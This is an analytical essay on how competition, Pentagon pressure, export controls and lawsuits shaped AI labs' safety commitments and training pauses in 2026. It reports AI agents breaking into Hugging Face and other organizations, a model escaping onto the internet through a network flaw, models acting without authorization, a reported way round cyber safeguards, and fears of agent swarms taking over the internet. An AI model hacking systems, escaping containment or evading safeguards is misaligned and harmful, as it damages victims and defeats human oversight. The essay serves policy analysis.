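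Former employees' accounts would also become more useful. Lawyers could ask witnesses which test they meant, what they saw themselves and who told them the rest, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge the answers. That would settle many doubts about anonymous sources, at least for the events in the case.

A trial has already made internal evidence about OpenAI public. During *Musk v. Altman* in spring 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations said the trial was revealing new evidence that the company had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) sets out the coalition's demand that Bonta reopen the deal that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. The coalition already opposed that deal, so its reading of the evidence is not neutral.

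But the court may never need to decide why OpenAI acted as it did. To prove fraud under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a business practice was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone intended to deceive. In a nuisance claim, what OpenAI knew about the danger matters more than whether it was racing a rival. California could therefore win without proving that competition caused OpenAI's conduct. In the introduction to its complaint, the state blames growth and speed and doesn't mention competitors, and a company with no rivals might still have wanted to grow quickly.

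The case also concerns how OpenAI tested its models in 2026. It is unlikely to reveal much about GPT-4o's launch date or how much computing power the Superalignment team received, unless the state persuades the judge that these topics are relevant to the company's culture. The two sides might also settle before trial, which could keep the most informative documents confidential.

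## Pressure from governments and the race with China

Companies have sometimes justified weaker promises by pointing to foreign rivals of the United States instead of their own competitors. The US government has also pressured them, both as a regulator and as a customer. Geopolitics and commerce are hard to separate because a defence contract can serve national security and also bring in money. This overlap is clearest in the companies' limits on military use.

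### Selling to the military

In 2018, many Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage and target weapons. Google declined to renew the contract and promised not to use AI in weaponry (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). Its AI principles came to list four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance five days later.

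Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that the 2018 principles needed updating because the technology had evolved, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security (Fortune, 2025).

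Although that is a reason to help a democratic country's army, it is a poor reason to drop the surveillance pledge, which ruled out only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Hassabis and Manyika didn't cite revenue in the passages Fortune quotes, but the change also let Google compete for the kind of contract it had given up in 2018.

Other companies moved in the same direction. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors that November, although its general terms barred military use. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to make a deal to work on classified US military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reported that by February 2026, OpenAI,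 Google and xAI had all agreed that their Pentagon work would not be subject to the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

OpenAI and Meta made their changes before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so pressure from his administration can't explain them. The sequence is equally consistent with companies rallying to support national defence and with companies following one another into a new market.

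All of these are limits on what customers may do with a model, and they are separate from the promises in a safety framework. Heron's developer could sell Heron to an army and still run every test in its framework, or refuse all military work and skip the tests. An autonomous drone might also run on a model too weak to come near a capability threshold. A change in one kind of promise is therefore weak evidence about the other. Google rewrote its safety framework in the same month that it dropped its weapons pledge, tightening some parts and loosening others.

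### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic kept two limits on military use and was penalized for it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes the company's account, given in a court petition. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. So it too had given up most of its limits on military use before the dispute became public.

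On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract if it didn't drop the last two. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, set a deadline of 5:01 pm that Friday, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. After that, Parnell said, the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its work.

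Anthropic's chief executive refused the day before the deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower, because he thought they might prove critical to national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. He also pointed out that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other. It was threatening to label Claude a security risk, but also to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of its safeguards, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

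In the same statement, Amodei stressed the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat authoritarian states, and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company can evidently accept the argument for a race with such states and still keep some limits.

The Pentagon carried out its threat to label Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company received the letter on 4 March and that the label applied only to the use of Claude directly in the department's contracts, so most customers were unaffected. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

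The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). In August she ruled this designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

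The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block tasks the department considered authorized.

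Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that this reading could cover every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

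In Han and colleagues' model, pledges work when developers who break them face a penalty, but here the government penalized a developer for keeping its limits. The ruling could also affect safety frameworks, because training a model to refuse help with cyberattacks also builds a restriction into it. The same reasoning might apply if the Pentagon wanted that help.

### Two events on one day

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out the coincidence. The longer sequence of dates makes it less likely that the company was giving in to the Pentagon, although the shared date gives that impression.

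| Date | Safety policy | Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Anthropic staff discuss a policy like version 3.0, and Karnofsky begins pushing for it | |
| March 2025 | | The Defense Department starts using Claude |
| September 2025 | | The department demands "all lawful uses" |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0, without the pause pledge | Hegseth issues his ultimatum |
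| 26 February 2026 | | Amodei refuses |
| 4 March 2026 | | Anthropic receives the designation letter |

By Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he began pushing for the change about seven months before the Pentagon made its demand. Hegseth's demands, as Parnell and Amodei described them, concerned surveillance and weapons, not the pause pledge. Anthropic rejected them two days after dropping the pledge. The Pentagon gave Anthropic nothing in return for the new policy, if Anthropic meant it as a concession.

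An anonymous source familiar with Anthropic's plans told Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy change was "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks. The source may well have wanted to protect the company, but the dates support the claim. In a CNN interview, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also attributed the change to Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than to military pressure.

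Politics may still have had some influence. The dispute over military use was about five months old when Anthropic published the new policy. The company evidently cared about its standing in Washington, since it had recently put a former deputy chief of staff to Trump on its board, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Anthropic had also cited the anti-regulatory mood there, but that mood mattered to the company largely for a competitive reason, because it meant the government was unlikely to restrain its rivals.

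### Washington's own position

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Companies could still share their results voluntarily, but one that had skipped a test no longer had a reporting duty under the order.

The administration also opposed state laws that might have filled the gap. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ban on enforcing such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeeded against laws like California's, they would remove one of the few legal penalties companies face for breaking their own safety frameworks.

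This stance gives companies less reason to write strict rules in the hope of heading off stricter laws, but it doesn't force them to weaken their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, under the same administration.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

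The accord goes further on outside checks than the Seoul commitments, which only asked companies to explain how outsiders were involved. But its four measures don't include a capability threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model, both of which were in the Seoul text. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company might choose an undemanding one. The signatories said it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. A law would help a company that wants to be careful but worries that its rivals won't be.

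### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Trump said at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he had China particularly in mind.

Opponents of slowing down argue that the first country to build far more capable AI would gain a lasting military and economic advantage. They say Chinese developers are close enough behind that the United States could lose its lead if it delayed, and that those developers wouldn't slow down in return. They also argue that a world in which China led would be more dangerous than one in which American companies moved too fast. If all of this is true, even a well-meant pause could make things worse.

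The claim that China won't slow down is hard to dismiss, because American law can't bind Chinese developers working in China. Gan found a limit to what one lab can achieve by slowing down alone, and the same could be true of countries.

But the argument depends on how big the lead is and how long the precautions take. If American companies were six months ahead, spending two more weeks on tests wouldn't lose them the race, while a pause of several years might. Many of the promises that companies missed or weakened would have taken little time to keep. For example, publishing a system card on time or naming a risk tier would hardly have helped China.

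Trump's description of the race could also make it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a contest with no prize for second place has an enmity of 1, the level at which the leading team takes the fewest precautions for a given lead. But a country would gain little from being the first to build an AI it couldn't control.

Some precautions also help protect the American lead over China. If a developer does not secure its model's weights, a foreign government can steal them and catch up without doing the research. Concern about China is therefore a reason for strict security rules, yet Anthropic's 2026 policy moved protection against state attackers from its requirements to its recommendations for the industry. Amodei also favours limits on chip exports to China, which could preserve the American lead without cutting safety tests.

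The argument also applies better to national policy than to a single company's choices. If Heron's developer skips a test to beat a rival in the same city, the United States gains little, because one of the two would have led anyway. A law requiring both to run the test would remove the pressure to skip it, although it might still slow the country as a whole. Companies explaining particular changes have mostly referred to other developers in general, and the launches closest to their own have usually come from American rivals.

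### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

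Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cyber tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted at the time, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic for the government's reasons. The Commerce Department later allowed release to specific trusted partners. It ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

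So the US government does not always push AI developers to move faster. But the order fits a concern about foreign rivals better than a general concern about safety, because it restricted foreigners and left Anthropic legally free to keep serving Americans, who could have exploited the same weakness. It also applied to only one company, which was suing the government at the time. Without knowing the government's reasons, it is hard to tell whether Commerce would have treated another developer the same way.

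The government also sent conflicting messages about safeguards. In March the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions on Claude, and in June the Commerce Department issued an order because, by Anthropic's account, users might get around such restrictions too easily. Anthropic had little choice but to obey the June order, so the suspension is not evidence that a company will hold back a valuable model voluntarily.

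## Delays and pauses in 2026

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed down several times in 2026 without a government order. By August, such delays had contradicted the title of Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, which came out the week Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. If competition always defeated safety commitments, companies would rarely accept costly delays, so how far the 2026 delays count against that claim depends on what they cost and whether the companies were only following rules they had already published.

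### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named the other four. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

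OpenAI's 2025 framework pledged to halt development of a Critical model without adequate safeguards, but this only partly explains the pauses. On 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it applied its strictest controls to the model and left much of the work on it paused, but allowed some training that met the new standard. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, four days after restarting the large run for later versions of the model. By then it considered its safeguards adequate. The pledge therefore probably influenced what OpenAI did in August, although its strict terms never required OpenAI to stop developing Astra. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, and nothing in the framework required the wider pause that followed it.

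OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not quantify either. It did estimate that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Monitoring may end up costing more than the pause, because the pause lasted only two weeks, or about 4% of a year, while OpenAI has to pay for monitoring as long as it continues.

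On 14 September, Sam Altman wrote that competition between American companies was no excuse for recklessness, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Six days later, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in OpenAI's network settings. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, reported that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

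OpenAI went further than its published rules required. Its August rules on serious alerts called only for pausing the activity in question, not all work on its most capable models. OpenAI has also built a control system that can cut off the models' output within 35 seconds of an order, which should make future stops easier to carry out.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, but the claim is believable. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If the pause had idled all the agents, OpenAI would have lost more than 33 days' worth of its researchers' work. The real loss was probably smaller, since the pause covered only the most capable models.

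### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later told a committee of British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and that its alignment hadn't progressed enough. He called the decision evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

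OpenAI's decision to give up the launch is fairly good evidence that it followed its own framework, which allows the release of a highly capable model only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The company decided that this model's safeguards did not. No other decision in 2026 matches a published rule so closely, although OpenAI itself judged what was sufficient.

But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement. Some of the model's faults would also have put customers off. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behaviour, and few businesses want an agent that acts without authorization. Hermle and Leicht expected even profit-maximizers to fix that kind of problem. The failure to refuse harmful requests is better evidence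 against their view, because refusals mostly protect people who aren't customers.

### Anthropic's summer halt and winter delay

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organizations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The company halted outside cyber tests and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a pause of this kind. No rule in Anthropic's policy clearly required either step. Stopping the tests also had a drawback for safety, because Anthropic would learn less about what the models could do.

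Anthropic said its larger delay did not follow a new incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed federal legislation and listed steps the company was taking voluntarily. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

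According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that the company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and many of the 18,000 issues could be trivial.

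If Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, six weeks is a long delay. A developer with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays".

Anthropic's policy no longer required any of this, though since April it had included a statement that the company would "strongly consider" a pause. In February, Jared Kaplan had argued that stopping training at Anthropic wouldn't help anyone. A six-week delay is much smaller than the pause he had in mind, but it shows that Anthropic thought it could hold back somewhat on its own without losing too much.

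### Two weeks instead of two months

Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

The effect of a delay depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces. Suppose Heron would let its developer's staff work twice as fast as the previous model does. If they keep using the older model during a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken seven days with Heron, so the wait sets them back seven days. A 90-day wait would set them back 45 days.

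Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic chose less than a quarter of the shortest period he thinks right. Global News took the gap as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to balance safety against investors' wish for new models. Amodei answered, correctly, that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The gap is still good evidence that competition influenced the decision, because Amodei leads the company that fell short of his own recommendation.

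### Restricted releases

Companies can also limit who can use a finished model. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software, to selected users. By June it had publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy didn't include cyberattacks among the dangerous abilities it covered, so it probably didn't require the limit on Mythos.

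OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but gave its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and planned to add more defenders later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

A company that restricts a release gives up sales to everyone else, at least for a while, but the restriction can also be good business. A company short of computing power may prefer to serve a few large customers, and a model described as too dangerous for the public gets a lot of attention. Argon is the weakest of these cases because a restricted release is also an ordinary way to launch a product.

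| Case | Length | Did a published rule require it? | Cost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos limited to selected users | Spring 2026 | Probably not | Lost general sales, no figure | Public got Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, by June |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer; largest run held until 28 August | Partly | "Great cost and delays", no figure | Training resumed under new controls |
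| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and riskier training | Several weeks in summer | Not clearly | No figure | The training pause was temporary |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days after 20 September | No, not so broadly | "A real competitive cost", no figure | The pause ended |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Yes, on OpenAI's judgement of the risk | A planned launch | No known release |
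| Google restricts access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | No | Much of a typical lead | May be extended |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | No | "Costly delays", no figure | In force |
| Anthropic's wait before new models help build successors | 14 days for each model | No, it is a new rule | Probably small | May be lengthened |

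Most of these measures ended, or will end, once the company is satisfied with its safeguards. A pause to fix safeguards should end when they are fixed, so ending it then isn't going back on it. But in each case, the company itself decided whether the safeguards were fixed.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down less than their warnings might suggest, though Altman had said openly that by setting a pace he didn't mean stopping. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra days before its September warnings about ever more powerful models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had also kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's pause applied to new releases, so existing customers lost nothing.

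### Why they held back

The most convincing explanation for the summer and September pauses is that the companies' own models had just broken into other people's computers or escaped onto the internet. OpenAI stopped work immediately after the Hugging Face incident and again after 20 September, and Anthropic halted after discovering three break-ins. Engineers whose containment has just failed have an obvious reason to stop and fix it, whatever their rivals are doing.

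But an incident doesn't always lead to a pause. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google doesn't appear to have announced a training pause in response. OpenAI may therefore have paused partly because of publicity as well as the danger, since the victim had detected its attack and so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet.

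Anthropic denies that an incident prompted its November delay. But in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had convinced him to slow down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and there had been the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a swarm of agents like the one in that attack could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. So the attack helped to change Anthropic's policy, even if no new incident triggered the delay.

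The companies' written commitments explain less. OpenAI's framework applied to GPT-6.1 Astra and partly to the August pause, but Anthropic's longest training delay came nine months after it had withdrawn the pledge that might have required one, so that pledge can hardly be the reason. Years of making voluntary commitments may have produced staff and leaders who took delays seriously, but outsiders can't use that to predict when the next delay will come.

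Fear of lawsuits could also have encouraged restraint. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI on 3 August, and a company under investigation benefits from showing that it stopped. But California didn't sue until 16 November, well after both of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic announced its delay two weeks after that suit and less than three weeks after four advocacy groups sued it and its rivals. However, Amodei proposed that new federal law leave existing liability intact, so that following the rules wouldn't protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. A company acting mainly out of fear of lawsuits would be more likely to ask for protection from them.

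Some observers suspected that Anthropic's warnings were meant to impress investors. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned about systems that could build their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering days before. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations of Amodei's September essay, but took Amodei's worries at face value.

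Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. That was too late for the delay to attract buyers to the offering, though a sceptic could say Anthropic waited because the news might have put them off. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had fallen below the offering price the week before, and a one-day rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that the delay did much damage to Anthropic's share price.

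The remaining explanation is that the companies want rules that would burden their rivals. Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else, and a speed limit for all would help keep them there. China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. OpenAI would base its shared standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

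This motive could explain the proposals for legislation much better than it could explain the pauses. A leader that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up, so pausing would be an odd way to hurt them. The pauses might still help the companies persuade lawmakers, and Altman and Brockman cited theirs when they asked for shared standards.

### If everyone else does it too

When companies endorsed a pause in mid-2026, they made it depend on others joining. Anthropic addressed its June call for a pause to the major AI laboratories jointly. In July it supported a letter from employees across the industry asking for the means to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's statement that Amodei, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. Kaplan was among them. His signature didn't contradict what he had said in February, because the letter didn't ask Anthropic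 to stop alone.

Amodei's September plan made the same distinction. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, which was to admit outside evaluators. Common limits on the pace of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to take part, and some forms of coordination would be legal only with government help. The last step would involve governments such as China's. By November Amodei was proposing laws to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would be close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but would apply to every developer.

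Companies that want to be careful but are afraid of losing would act this way, but so would companies that want credit for a pause they don't think will happen, particularly as Trump had rejected a slowdown. The smaller steps they took alone are therefore more informative than their endorsements. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI would act unilaterally while the industry worked out shared standards, and the company did so in September.

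### Promises that someone can check

Amodei's one unilateral commitment in September was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how they are trained. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

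Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is some of the better evidence for a race to the top, since a direct rival quickly matched a demanding promise. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't back any specific policy. He thought research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

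The evaluators matter because outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's other new promises. Nobody outside the company can see when pretraining starts or whether a researcher used a new model on day 13, but an evaluator with access to its records could.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The report shows that METR had real access and used it to reach a finding that outsiders couldn't have reached alone. But it measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not whether the company was keeping its commitments.

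Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the pledge excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because neither company is giving evaluators the full access of an employee. He thinks protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing to hide. That is an understandable reason to limit access, but "employee-like" was the most demanding part of the promise. The companies could publish a list of the systems, records and meetings that evaluators can't see, so readers can judge how far the access falls short.

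Amodei made another promise in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Evaluators couldn't easily check this promise because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how those leaders would find out that they were wrong.
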